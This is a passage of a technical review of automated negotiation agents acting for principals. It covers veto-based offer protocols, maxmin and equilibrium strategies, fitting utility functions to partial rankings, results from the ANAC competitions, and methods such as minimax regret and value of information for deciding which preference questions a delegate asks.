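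The proof uses six deals. The principal ranks them A, B, C, D, E, F, the counterparty ranks them C, D, B, A, E, F, and the principal's delegate opens. With full information, the result is C. If the principal had ranked C and D last, the result would have been B, which the principal prefers to C under its true ranking. So the delegate gains by acting as though its principal ranked C and D last, and a counterparty that doesn't know the true ranking can't detect the bluff. The bluff works because the delegate no longer uses its vetoes on E and F, which the counterparty wants to avoid anyway.

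Erlich, Hazon and Kraus also analyze the maxmin strategy, which maximizes a party's worst-case result. The delegate separates the better deals on the principal's list from the worst ones, which it has enough vetoes to avoid. It offers only the better deals, accepts any of them, and rejects all others. With seven deals, this guarantees one of the principal's top four. With ten, it guarantees one of the top six for the opener and one of the top five for the other party. The guarantee holds even if the counterparty is irrational or malicious, and no strategy can guarantee more.

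The strategy requires very little information from the principal, who only needs to sort the deals into a better half and a worse half, without ranking them within each half. This is enough because the dividing line between the halves never moves as long as the delegate follows the strategy.

The strategy does not determine which of the better deals to offer, and a careless choice can leave both principals with a worse deal than they could have had. If both rank five deals the same way, for example, one delegate could offer their shared third choice and the other would accept it. Erlich, Hazon and Kraus suggest always offering the principal's favourite remaining deal. This doesn't improve the guarantee, but if both sides do it, the resulting deal is Pareto-efficient. If the party making the successful offer prefers another deal, that deal must already have failed because it was in the worse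 part of the other party's ranking.

Maxmin play leads to the same deal as full information unless the worse parts of the two parties' rankings overlap. Suppose the principal ranks five deals, from best to worst, A, B, C, D, E, and the counterparty ranks them C, A, B, E, D. Both want to avoid D and E, and each would accept any of the other three.

| Who knows the other side's ranking | Deal if the principal opens | Deal if the counterparty opens |
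|---|---|---|
| Both | A | A |
| Neither, and both offer favourites first | A | C |
| Only the counterparty | C | C |
| Only the principal | A | A |

An informed party facing a maxmin player should pick its own favourite from the deals that player will accept. Here the counterparty insists on C. If the principal's delegate opens with A, the counterparty rejects it and offers C, which the delegate accepts. The principal gets its third choice instead of its first. The delegate still secures its guarantee, but the counterparty gets all the remaining gains. In this analysis the delegate also learns nothing from the rejection of A.

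Maxmin play assumes that the counterparty may do anything. In a robust-optimization equilibrium, which is less pessimistic, each party assumes the worst about the other's ranking but expects the other to play its strategy sensibly. Every pair of maxmin strategies is such an equilibrium. The worst ranking a party can face is the exact reverse of its own. The two better parts then share only one deal, the lowest-ranked in the party's own better part, and no other strategy can improve on it in this case.

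The result gives a delegate little practical guidance, because it depends only on each strategy's worst case. Opening with the principal's favourite and opening with its fourth choice of seven both count as equilibrium play. A delegate would probably want to know which offer does better against typical counterparties, and that requires probabilities or data.

### People against people and against an agent

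Hazon and colleagues recruited 150 people, with an average age of 24, for the experiment through an online platform for computer science undergraduates at their universities. Each participant had to agree with a colleague on one of seven cities for a company retreat. The researchers made up both rankings and showed them to both sides. The ten problems ranged from identical rankings to completely reversed ones.

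A hundred participants negotiated with each other in pairs, and fifty negotiated with an agent that followed the equilibrium strategies. Participants didn't know whether they faced a person or a program. The article reports 1,500 negotiations per group, but fifty pairs or individuals with ten problems each make 500. The researchers excluded negotiations in which someone responded in under a second or took more than 100 seconds. The totals below are based on the article's counts of the remaining results, and the figures for offers per negotiation are the article's own.

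| | Two people | Person and agent |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations analysed | 462 | 478 |
| Reached the equilibrium deal | 56% | 67% |
| Reached any deal the rational compromise rule picks | 69% | 80% |
| Reached an inefficient deal, in the eight problems that had one | 22% | 11% |
| Average number of offers | 2.2 | 4.7 |

People reached the equilibrium deal far more often than the roughly 14% expected from choosing a city at random. The equilibrium deal was the most common result between people in eight of the ten problems. In the other two, the most common result was the second deal that the rational compromise rule allows.

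But people also made mistakes that strategy can't explain. In one problem, both participants in each pair ranked New York first and could see that they agreed, yet 18 of the 48 pairs chose another city. This left both participants worse off, so it looks like inattention or confusion. The article doesn't mention paying participants for good results.

In negotiations between people, at least 60% of the responses in every problem matched the equilibrium strategy, but fewer than 20% of the offers did. Full equilibrium play would have taken seven offers, most of them for cities the other side was bound to reject, but people tended to propose a reasonable compromise early. The low figure for offers somewhat exaggerates how far they departed from equilibrium, because proposing the equilibrium deal straight away is sometimes as good as the researchers' strategy. People who faced the agent made more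 offers that matched the equilibrium strategy, perhaps because they responded to the agent's poor offers with poor offers of their own.

In seven of the ten problems, the agent's average result was significantly better than that of people who had played the same role against other people, by between 0.3 and 1.1 places in the ranking. The other three problems showed no significant difference. Hazon and colleagues point out that earlier equilibrium-following agents had often done badly against people. They attribute this agent's success largely to the protocol, under which people readily accept the equilibrium deal and have no reason to accept the agent's early offers, which they rank low.

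Some of the agent's advantage came from exploiting people's errors. In one problem, the equilibrium deal was Buenos Aires, the person's first choice and the agent's second. The agent opened by offering Tokyo, which both sides ranked low, and most people rejected it. About a quarter of the participants then offered Buenos Aires. This was a mistake, because the agent could reject it and steer the negotiation to London, its own favourite and the person's third choice. The person should have offered another city that both disliked. London was the agreed city in 29 of 47 negotiations with the agent, compared with 7 of 46 between people.

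An equilibrium strategy can also hurt the agent's own side, because it relies on the counterparty to reject a terrible offer, and a tired or careless person may accept it. Six of the 47 people accepted Tokyo, the agent's sixth choice out of seven. The maxmin strategy avoids this risk because it never offers a deal from the worse half of the principal's ranking. An agent acting for a real principal should think hard before offering a flat that the principal would hate to live in, even if it is certain that the other side will refuse.

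The experiment tests how well an agent negotiates when it has a perfect ranking, but it doesn't test elicitation, because the agent had no human principal. People with real money or a home at stake would probably pay more attention and make fewer errors for the agent to exploit. They might also refuse a deal out of anger or walk away, and the protocol allows neither. Places gained in a ranking don't measure how much a principal would benefit.

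Real counterparties would also have good reason to hide their rankings, whereas the agent in the experiment could see its counterparty's ranking. Hazon and colleagues left negotiation with unknown rankings to future work. The maxmin strategy allows so many offers that they would first have had to decide which ones the agent should make.

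## Estimating utilities from a partial ranking

The strategies for alternating offers require the principal to have ranked every deal, or at least sorted them all into a better half and a worse half. If there are thousands of possible deals, a principal might rank a few dozen, and the delegate has to work out where the rest belong. Most agents built for this problem fit a numerical utility function to the partial ranking and then bargain as if its values were the principal's actual utilities.

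### Adding up the issues

Ordinal regression means fitting a numerical function to data that give only an order. In negotiation, the function is nearly always additive. Each issue has a weight, and each option for that issue has a value between 0 and 1. The utility of a package is the sum of its options' values, each multiplied by the weight of its issue, so an option contributes the same amount whatever else the package contains.

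This assumption saves the principal a lot of work, because five issues with four options each make 1,024 packages but only 20 contributions. A comparison between two packages also gives the delegate information about every other package that shares an option with either.

The best-known methods of this kind are the UTA family (from *utilités additives*), which Eric Jacquet-Lagrèze and Yannis Siskos introduced in 1982. They use linear programming, which finds the best values of unknowns under linear constraints. UTA needs a complete ranking of the outcomes on the principal's list, though the list can be short. In 1973, V. Srinivasan and Allan Shocker had already used linear programming to estimate the weights of issues from pairwise comparisons, but their method required the value of each option in advance. In *Automated Negotiations under User Preference Uncertainty* (2018), Tsimpoukis, Baarslag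 and colleagues estimate weights and values together from any set of comparisons.

### The linear programme

The unknowns are the contributions, one for each option of each issue, and none may be negative. Each comparison adds one constraint. If the principal prefers package P to package Q, the contributions in P should add up to at least as much as those in Q. A ranking of d packages needs only d − 1 of these constraints, one for each adjacent pair, because the others follow from them.

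A principal may give answers that no additive function fits, so each constraint also has a nonnegative slack variable z. The constraint becomes u(P) − u(Q) + z ≥ 0, where z is the amount by which the fitted utilities contradict that answer. The programme finds the contributions that minimise total slack.

Setting every contribution to zero would satisfy all the constraints so far, so the delegate also needs to know the principal's favourite package. The last constraint sets that package's utility to 1.

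Tsimpoukis and colleagues suggest that leftover slack can reveal mistakes in the principal's answers. But the programme as they write it can always reach zero slack, even if the principal says both that P is better than Q and that Q is better than P. If there are m issues and every option contributes 1/m, every package is worth 1 and every comparison holds as a tie. Their estimates were accurate in tests, so their solver must have returned something better than this flat solution, but the objective gives better solutions no advantage over it. Requiring the preferred package to win each comparison by a small margin would fix both problems.

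### Price and delivery

Suppose a principal is buying a desk and wants a low price and fast delivery. The price can be low or high, and delivery can be fast or slow. These preferences settle five of the six comparisons between the four packages. The only informative question is whether the principal prefers a low price with slow delivery to a high price with fast delivery, and the principal says yes.

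The worst option on each issue contributes 0 and the best package is worth 1, so if a low price contributes w, fast delivery must contribute 1 − w. The principal's answer means that w ≥ 1 − w, so w is at least 1/2. Price therefore matters at least as much as delivery, but every w from 1/2 to 1 fits the ranking with no slack, so all of these values are optimal solutions to the programme. Many solvers return an endpoint of the range, which means either that price and delivery matter equally or that delivery doesn't matter at all.

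As with the three flats, the delegate now has a complete ranking but may still need to know w to decide whether to gamble. Suppose the supplier offers a low price with slow delivery, and holding out gives a 70% chance of getting fast delivery as well and a 30% chance of the worst package. Holding out has an expected utility of 0.7, so the delegate should do it only if w is below 0.7.

More options make w matter even without gambles, and they also help to reveal it. Suppose the supplier adds a medium price, which the principal values exactly halfway between the other two. A medium price with fast delivery is worth w/2 + 1 − w, which is more than the value of a low price with slow delivery, w, only if w is below 2/3. The delegate doesn't know which package the principal prefers, but once the principal has compared them, the delegate will know which side of 2/3 w is on. Each further comparison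 can narrow the range again, so a long enough ranking can determine an additive utility function almost completely without the principal giving any numbers.

But these numbers measure how the principal trades one issue against another, not the principal's attitude to risk. Suppose the delegate has found that w is exactly 0.55, but the principal is cautious and evaluates gambles by the square root of the fitted utility. The ranking of the packages stays the same, but accepting the supplier's offer is now worth √0.55, or about 0.74, which is better than holding out. So a delegate can recover the ranking perfectly and still turn down an offer that its principal would have taken.

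### Tests on simulated energy trades

Tsimpoukis and colleagues tested their method on an imaginary cooperative whose members trade electricity. The issues were how much energy to buy or sell in each period and the type of energy. They used two versions, one with 147 possible outcomes and one with 7,203. They gave the delegate a ranking of some of the outcomes and compared its estimates with the simulated principal's true utilities.

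With about 50 ranked outcomes, the estimated ranking of all the outcomes was almost identical to the true one, with a Spearman correlation close to 1 (like Kendall's tau, it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones). Fifty outcomes is a third of the smaller domain but less than 1% of the larger one. The larger domain needed few extra comparisons because it has fewer than twice as many contributions to estimate (31 instead of 17), even though it has 49 times as many outcomes.

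A high correlation is easier to get than it sounds. In another test on the larger domain, when the researchers gave the delegate the true value of every option but no comparisons, and set the five weights equal, the correlation was already above 0.7.

They also ran a 180-round negotiation against an opponent that never accepted an offer. The delegate's strategy set a target utility for each round, and they measured how far its offers strayed from those it would have made with the true utilities. The deviations added up to 0.120 with 50 ranked outcomes, and to 2.564 for a crude method that gave each option points for appearing high in the ranking. Utility ran from 0 to 1, so even the crude method was off by only about 0.014 per round. This shows that the delegate could make the offers it intended, but the test produced no deals whose quality could be measured.

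### Utilities with uncertainty attached

The linear programme returns a single set of numbers, with no indication of which ones are guesses. *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models* (Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag, 2019) keeps track of the uncertainty by using a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. It gives every outcome a hidden score, with a best guess, a margin of error and a correlation with the score of every other outcome. Similar outcomes have strongly correlated scores.

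When the principal prefers P to Q, the delegate raises its estimate of P's utility and lowers its estimate of Q's. It also raises its estimates for outcomes that resemble P more than Q, and lowers them for outcomes that resemble Q more. The model allows for ties and some noise in the answers. It requires a sensible measure of similarity between outcomes, but doesn't require utility to be additive.

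The hidden scores have no natural scale, so Leahu and colleagues convert them into ranks. An outcome's utility is the number of outcomes, including itself, that score no higher than it does. If the delegate isn't sure of the order, it averages the outcome's possible ranks, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose it knows that flat A is better than flat C but gives flat B a 30% chance of being the best, 50% of being in the middle and 20% of being the worst. The expected utility of B is 0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1, or 2.1. For A it is 2.7.

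Suppose the counterparty has offered B, and the delegate thinks there is a 60% chance that it would agree to A instead. The model covers only the next step and counts a rejected offer as worth nothing, so proposing A is worth 0.6 × 2.7, or 1.62. Accepting B is worth 2.1, so the delegate should accept it. But the delegate could first ask the principal to compare A with B. If the principal prefers B, accepting it is worth 3. If the principal prefers A, proposing A is worth 1.8 and accepting B only about 1.7, so the delegate should propose A. On average, asking first is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1.8, or 2.16, slightly more than the 2.1 from accepting B without asking. The question is useful because the answer could change what the delegate does, and the delegate asks it if the gain outweighs the inconvenience to the principal.

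Leahu and colleagues tried this on ten items arranged along a spectrum, like colours. The simulated principal valued them between 1 and 10. The delegate began without knowing either side's preferences, and its fallback was the principal's worst item. When asking questions carried no penalty, it asked about 10 of the 45 possible comparisons and got an item worth 7.66 on average. The same one-step strategy with full knowledge of both sides' preferences would have got 8, so the delegate reached 96% of that.

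A delegate that chose its questions and its stopping point at random scored 4.80 when questions carried no penalty, but it asked only about four questions. The runs in which each question reduced the final utility by 2% allow a fairer comparison, because both delegates asked slightly more than four questions. After the penalty, the delegate that chose its questions carefully scored 6.89 and the random one scored 4.22.

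Converting to ranks spaces the outcomes evenly, so both tenants from the first section end up with utilities of (3, 2, 1). Once the delegate knows the complete ranking, the model has no uncertainty left, even though the ranking doesn't show how much worse B is than A. Leahu and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the model contains no beliefs that the principal's comparisons could never confirm. For a delegate deciding whether to gamble, however, this certainty seems unjustified.

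### The competition in 2019

Researchers have entered negotiating programs in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) every year since 2010. Until 2019, agents in its main league usually knew their own utility function, but that year they received only a ranking of some of the possible deals (Baarslag, 2019, *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition 2019*). The organisers generated each ranking from a hidden additive utility function, which they also used to score the final deal. They told participants in the call for entries that the function was additive.

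*Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) reports the results for 21 agents, each of which negotiated with every other agent five times in each scenario. In each negotiation, two agents alternated offers for up to 1,000 rounds. Unlike in the veto protocol, they could repeat an offer, and either could walk away and receive its own walk-away utility. They knew nothing about each other's preferences and couldn't learn from earlier negotiations. Prizes went to the agent with the highest average utility and the agent with the highest average product of the two sides' utilities. This product resembles the Nash product but doesn't subtract the walk-away points.

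The table shows the three winners of each prize, as ANAC's *Tenth International Automated Negotiating Agents Competition* (2019) lists them. The techniques come from Aydoğan and colleagues and from *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis, 2020).

| Agent | Technique | Own utility (place) | Product of utilities (place) |
|---|---|---|---|
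| AgentGG | Statistical frequencies | 0.76 (1st) | 0.54 (5th) |
| KakeSoba | Tabu search | 0.74 (2nd) | 0.53 (7th) |
| SAGA | Genetic algorithm | 0.73 (3rd) | 0.54 (4th) |
| winkyAgent | Gradient descent | 0.71 (7th) | 0.56 (1st) |
| FSEGA2019 | Bayesian estimation | 0.70 (8th) | 0.55 (2nd) |
| AgentGP | Gaussian process | 0.69 (10th) | 0.55 (3rd) |

Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that an agent can reconstruct enough of the true utility function from a ranking of some deals. The scores are consistent with this, but the same agents didn't also play with their true utilities, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall from 1 came from poor estimates and how much from the other side's bargaining. The six agents each used a different technique and scored within 0.07 of each other, which suggests that the choice of technique mattered less than one might expect.

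### The competition in 2020

The following year, the ANAC (2020) rules made the problem easier in two ways. The ranking always included the principal's best and worst deals, and agents could buy further comparisons during the negotiation. *AhBuNe Agent* (Yildirim, Sunman and Aydoğan, 2023) reports that the tournament had 13 entrants and four scenarios. Agents received rankings of 10 out of 36 possible deals for booking a flight, 50 out of 192 for a trip to Japan, 50 out of 1,280 for a fitness plan and 75 out of 3,072 for a party. The share of deals ranked ranged from 28% for the flight to 2% for the party.

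| Finalist | Average utility | Cost of questions | Score | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Average utility of those deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AhBuNe Agent | 0.662 | 0.007 | 0.655 | 52% | 0.86 |
| Hamming Agent | 0.648 | 0 | 0.648 | 70% | 0.75 |
| Shine Agent | 0.659 | 0.019 | 0.640 | 68% | 0.74 |
| AgentKT | 0.664 | 0.030 | 0.634 | 54% | 0.86 |
| ANGELparty | 0.610 | 0 | 0.610 | 42% | 0.82 |

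These scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that never agreed to anything would have averaged about 0.4. Walking away was worth about 0.6 in two of the scenarios and 0.2 in the other two.

The winner, AhBuNe Agent, estimated its principal's utilities only roughly. It numbered the ranked deals from worst to best and, for each option, averaged the numbers of the deals that contained it. If the averages for an issue's options were far apart, it treated the issue as important. In an example with 20 ranked parties, those with a DJ averaged 10.2, those with recorded music 9.8 and those with a band 8.7, so music was the least important of the six issues. The averages for different locations varied about seven times as much. To make an offer, the agent started from the best deal it knew and changed some of the options. The maximum number of changes depended on how much time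 had passed, and the agent divided them between the more important and the less important issues.

This shortcut can go wrong if the ranked deals are an unlucky sample. If most of the parties with a band were also in a bad location, the shortcut would underestimate the band's utility. Yildirim and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes an even spread of options. A linear programme can separate the two effects if the ranking contains enough variety.

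AgentKT, which finished fourth, used a regression much like the linear programme of Tsimpoukis and colleagues. Ninagawa, Mohammad and Greenwald (2021) explain in *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* that the agent first ranked the issues by importance, by asking how bad it would be to spoil the best deal on one issue at a time. It then assigned evenly spaced weights, from 0.1 to 0.3 for five issues. In the desk example, the same formula gives price a weight of 3/4 and delivery 1/4, which is a sensible guess because it is the middle of the range that fits the ranking. In preliminary tests after the competition, the team got more accurate results by estimating the weights from the data.

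Two finalists asked no questions, and Ninagawa and colleagues infer from this that the initial rankings already contained enough information. Yildirim and colleagues suggest instead that those two may have lost because they knew too little about their principals. The results can't show which explanation is right, because the agents also differed in how hard they bargained. Hamming Agent closed far more deals than AhBuNe Agent, but on worse terms, and finished with nearly the same score.

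### Later work

Bagga and colleagues built an agent, ANESIA, that uses a search method modelled on swarms of fireflies to look for the additive function whose ranking has the highest Spearman correlation with the principal's partial ranking. In the desk example, every w strictly between 1/2 and 1 would give a perfect correlation (the endpoints create ties), so maximizing the correlation doesn't determine the weights either. ANESIA outperformed winners from 2017 to 2019 on both its own utility and the joint result. However, its developers had tuned its strategy using the principals' true utilities and against three of the 2019 agents, and the test opponents included agents from the 2019 league.

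The competition has since turned to other problems. In *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition at IJCAI 2026*, Baarslag (2026) asked for agents that try to mislead their opponents. Baarslag's call for the competition's human-agent league invited agents that negotiate with people, but the person is the counterparty, not the principal.

### When issues interact

If utilities are additive, a principal who prefers one option to another on some issue must keep that preference whatever happens on the other issues. A delegate can check this with rankings alone. Many ordinary preferences fail the test. For example, a tenant may prefer a bus pass to a parking space if the flat is in the city centre, but prefer the parking space if the flat is in the suburbs. Additive utilities can't represent both preferences, because the first requires the bus pass to contribute more than the parking space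 and the second requires it to contribute less.

A linear programme with a margin would need slack to fit these answers. By the reasoning of Tsimpoukis and colleagues, the slack would mean that the tenant had made a mistake. The tenant hasn't, so a delegate would be wrong to ask for a correction. A delegate can't tell from slack alone whether a principal is confused or has preferences that an additive function doesn't fit.

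Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, argue that additive functions are often too simple for real negotiations. In one of their examples, a buyer values the first of four items at 7 and the second at 5, but the two together are worth only 7. The third and fourth are worth 4 each, but only to a buyer who also has the second. Each item costs the seller 2. A delegate that added up the items' separate values would buy the first two and expect a joint gain of 8, but the actual gain would be 3. Buying the last three would give a joint gain of 7.

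The delegate can extend the additive model with a term for each pair of options that might interact. With five issues and four options each, the additive model has 15 contributions to estimate once the worst option on each issue is set to 0, and interactions between pairs add another 90. The principal would have to compare many more packages, which would remove much of the advantage over ranking everything. If only a few issues interact, the delegate can represent the issues as a graph that links each interacting pair. Robu and Klein show how to split such a graph into clusters and search each one separately. In one example with 100 yes-or-no issues, this reduces the number of evaluations from about 10^30 to a few hundred million. The method helps the delegate find good deals, but the delegate must first learn from the principal which issues interact.

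Many researchers still assume additivity. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) uses it to model both the person and the agent, and *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) scores each issue separately and adds the scores. The two ANAC leagues couldn't test the assumption, because the organisers had generated every ranking from an additive function.

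### Principals who are never wrong

All these tests used utility functions in place of human principals, so no answer was affected by error, fatigue or a change of mind. Leahu and colleagues allow for noisy answers in their model, but their simulated principal gave none. Tsimpoukis and colleagues leave the effect of errors in judgement to future work.

Real principals may also find the starting information harder to provide. The 2020 league gave agents the best and worst of 3,072 possible parties, but choosing even the best one is hard for a person. Someone who has to rank 75 parties, each with six features, will probably start to ignore some of the features. The ranking would then look perfectly additive and the delegate would fit it well, but it would reflect the person's shortcut rather than what they would enjoy.

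In simulations, researchers can also score the fitted utilities against a true utility function. For a real person, they would need another test, such as whether the fitted utilities predict comparisons the person hasn't made yet, or whether the person is happy with the deal a month later. None of these evaluations included either test.

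## Choosing which question to ask the principal

A principal has limited patience, so the delegate has to decide which questions to ask and when to stop. There are n! possible rankings of n outcomes, and one pairwise comparison may rule out no more than half of those that remain. In the worst case, a complete ranking therefore takes at least log2(n!) comparisons, which is 22 for ten outcomes and about 8,530 for a thousand. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), people chose which of two patients, each described by five features, should get a kidney, and typically took five to seven seconds per choice. At that pace, those 8,530 comparisons would take 12 to 17 hours.

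Finding only the principal's favourite takes fewer questions than ranking every outcome, since a knockout tournament among a thousand outcomes needs only 999 comparisons. But the counterparty may refuse the favourite, and then the delegate needs to know what to try next. Even so, most of the extra answers needed for a full ranking would make no difference to the deal.

### Minimax regret

One way to choose questions is to work out how much the principal could lose from the delegate's choice. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, keep every utility function u that fits the principal's answers so far, without treating any as more likely than another. If the delegate picks option x when y was available, the principal loses u(y) − u(x). The maximum regret of x is the largest such loss over every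 available y and every remaining u. The delegate picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is called the minimax regret.

In the previous section's desk example, a low price contributed w to the principal's utility, a medium price w/2, and fast delivery 1 − w. The principal's answers had shown only that w was between 1/2 and 1. Suppose the supplier now lets the delegate choose between two packages.

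| Package | Utility if w = 1/2 | Utility if w = 1 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low price, slow delivery | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Medium price, fast delivery | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without more information, the delegate should take the low price, which leaves the principal at most 0.25 worse off than the best choice would. If that is too much, the delegate should ask a question. Boutilier and colleagues suggest asking the principal to compare the delegate's current choice with the option it might most regret passing up. Here there are only two packages, so one answer reduces the regret to zero. With more packages, the delegate recalculates after each answer and stops when the regret is small enough.

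Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, studied questions in which the principal picks a favourite from a short list. They found that the best list to ask about is also the best list to recommend, so the delegate doesn't have to ask its principal about artificial options.

Boutilier and colleagues tested several ways of choosing questions on simulated customers. One task was to pick a rental car from 62 billion configurations, with 150 unknown numbers in the customer's utility function. The most successful strategy asked about the features of the current choice and of the alternative that could beat it by the most. It cut the minimax regret from about 18% of the best available utility to under 2% after 80 questions and almost to zero after 160. In a house-buying task, the regret fell from 40% to under 5% in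 about 120 questions. A strategy that always asked about the most uncertain number did much worse, because it asked about combinations that weren't for sale.

The usual objection to minimax regret is that it is too cautious, since it gives full weight to preferences that hardly anyone has. Boutilier and colleagues reply that regret falls quickly once the questions start, and that reliable probabilities for people's utility functions are hard to get. They also report that procurement clients wanted a guarantee that they weren't missing large savings, which an average can't provide. These are good reasons to use minimax regret when the options are fixed. In a negotiation, though, the option the delegate most regrets passing up may be one the counterparty would never accept, and minimax regret doesn't account for the probability of acceptance.

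### The value of an answer

A delegate that can assign probabilities to its principal's utilities can compare the average benefit of a question with the utility lost by asking it. Suppose the delegate has a deal with utility y and could switch to another whose utility u is unknown. Asking the principal for u reduces utility by c. If u is higher than y, the delegate switches and gains u − y. Otherwise it keeps the old deal and gains nothing. The average gain from asking is E[max(u − y, 0)], where E means the average over the possible values of u. The question is worthwhile only if this gain is more than c.

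The gain shrinks as y rises, so there is one break-even value, z, that solves

E[max(u − z, 0)] = c.

The delegate should ask about an unknown deal when the deal in hand is worth less than z. For example, suppose the unknown deal is worth 0 or 1 with equal chance, and asking lowers the delegate's payoff by 0.1. With a deal worth z in hand, the delegate gains 1 − z half the time and nothing otherwise, so asking breaks even when (1 − z)/2 = 0.1, which gives z = 0.8. If the deal in hand is worth 0.75, the delegate should still ask, even though the unknown deal is worth only 0.5 on average, because the average gain of 0.125 is more than the 0.1 lost by asking.

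A deal that is equally likely to be worth anything from 0.45 to 0.55 has the same average, but its z is only 0.4. Uncertainty raises the index because the delegate can discard a deal that turns out badly.

If there are several unknown deals, the delegate should ask about the one with the highest z first, and stop once the best deal found so far is worth more than every remaining z. The economist Martin Weitzman proved in 1979 that no other order does better on average. This saves a lot of computation because the delegate can calculate each z separately instead of considering every possible sequence of answers. But the result holds only if learning the utility of one deal reveals nothing about the others, which isn't true of packages that share options, such as two flats with balconies.

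### Asking during the negotiation

*Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation* (Baarslag and Gerding, 2015) applies Weitzman's index to a delegate that can consult its principal between offers. If the counterparty would accept a deal with probability p, and the delegate expects to get α if the counterparty refuses, then proposing the deal is worth pu + (1 − p)α. The delegate uses this value instead of u to calculate z. Once the counterparty has firmly rejected a deal, p is zero and the delegate has no reason to ask the principal about it.

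In one example, a delegate is negotiating to buy software for Alice, and the talks are about to end. Ending without a deal has a utility of 0.2 for her, and each question the delegate asks her subtracts 0.2 from the utility of the outcome.

| Deal | Alice's utility | Would the supplier accept? | Index z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | Yes | 0.37 |
| 2 | From 0.4 to 0.6 | Yes | 0.30 |
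| 3 | From 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% chance | 0.325 |

The delegate should ask about deal 1 and accept it if it is worth more than 0.325. Otherwise it should ask about deal 3 and then propose it whatever Alice says.

The delegate has to ask a question whose answer can't change anything because Baarslag and Gerding let it propose or accept only deals whose utility it knows. This rule ensures that Alice never ends up with something worse than no deal, but it is pointless here because deal 3 is certain to be worth at least 0.8. The recommended questions leave Alice with about 0.35 on average after their cost, while proposing deal 3 without asking her anything would give her 0.525.

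Baarslag and Gerding ran simulations on 200 scenarios, each with ten possible deals and a walk-away utility of 0.25. The index rule did significantly better than four simpler ways of choosing questions when each question lowered utility by between 0.1 and 0.7. Above about 0.65, it was best to ask nothing and walk away. All the strategies had the same restriction, so the simulations don't show how the index rule compares with acting on a good guess.

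*The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017) removes the restriction. Its delegate plans a series of offers, starting with the deal that has the highest expected utility. It then calculates how much knowing the answer to a question would improve the plan on average. This improvement is the value of information, and the delegate asks the question only if it exceeds the cost of asking.

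In one of their examples, a household trades energy with a neighbour. Suppose deal X is worth 0.7, deal Y is equally likely to be worth anything from 0.5 to 1, and the neighbour would accept each with probability 0.8. Y is worth 0.75 on average, so the delegate plans to propose Y first and X if the neighbour refuses. It could ask the household whether Y is worth more than 0.75. A yes would leave the plan unchanged, but a no would lower Y's average value to 0.625, and the delegate should then propose X first. The new order helps only if the neighbour would have accepted both deals, which has probability 0.64. The question is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.64 × (0.7 − 0.625) = 0.024. If X were worth only 0.6, the delegate would propose Y first whatever the answer, so the question would be worth nothing.

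Baarslag and Kaisers tested this on three scenarios from the 2012 negotiating agents competition. When a question cost less than 6% of the highest possible utility, their delegate did significantly better than one that asked nothing. At every cost tested, it also beat delegates that chose questions to reduce their uncertainty as much as possible. Knowing the principal's preferences more accurately doesn't help if they concern deals that the counterparty will refuse.

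*Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation* (Mohammad and Nakadai, 2019) compared the two approaches on ten competition scenarios with between 11 and 1,001 possible deals. Delegates that calculated the value of information got more utility than those that used the index, and the difference was statistically significant unless asking a question carried almost no penalty. In tests on random scenarios, the delegates that calculated the value of information also took more than a thousand times as long to choose their questions. With only ten possible deals, both approaches did nearly as well as a delegate that knew its principal's utilities from the start.

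In all these simulations the principal answers immediately, but a real one may be asleep or at work. *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation* gives the example of energy trades between neighbours that happen too quickly for people to take part, and distinguishes methods that query the principal during the negotiation from those that gather preferences beforehand. Ninagawa and colleagues explain that each agent in the 2020 competition ran one process to question its principal and another to negotiate. An agent that can't reach its principal in time has to ask its questions beforehand, guessing which ones will matter without having seen any offers.

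### What the questions demand of people

The index rule needs an exact utility for each deal the delegate asks about, but few people could say that a flat is worth 0.63 to them. Baarslag and Gerding point out that the delegate could work out the number from comparisons, but it would need several. With von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles between the best and worst outcomes, seven answers would narrow the utility to within 0.01. One question in the simulations could therefore mean seven questions for a person. Mohammad and Nakadai also object that finding the exact utility is often wasteful, because a single answer may already show that a deal isn't worth pursuing.

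Baarslag and Kaisers tested yes-or-no questions, which are easier to answer, but "Is this deal worth more than 0.7?" still makes sense only as a question about a gamble. Their method also lets the agent ask the principal to compare deals directly.

Minimax regret can use only direct comparisons, as in the desk example, if the delegate can assume something about the form of the utility function. This makes it the better fit for a principal who can only rank things. However, Boutilier and colleagues used gamble questions in their simulations and left comparisons for later work. All 80 questions about rental cars were gamble questions, which are harder to answer.

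The delegate also needs to know how much utility the principal loses by answering a question. A loss of 0.1 means that the principal would give up a tenth of the difference between the best and worst outcomes to avoid answering. That might be reasonable when ordering lunch, but not when choosing a home. The simulations used a range of losses, and Baarslag and Kaisers leave measuring the real ones to future work. A delegate using minimax regret can do without this measurement by stopping at a fixed level of regret, though someone still has to choose that level.

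### Answers that change

Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people give the same answer when asked the same question again. They asked participants which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated six of the pairs throughout. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 participants, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, but only 86 to 88% of the time when opinion was divided. Across both studies, people gave their usual answer to the divisive questions about 82 to 90% of the time.

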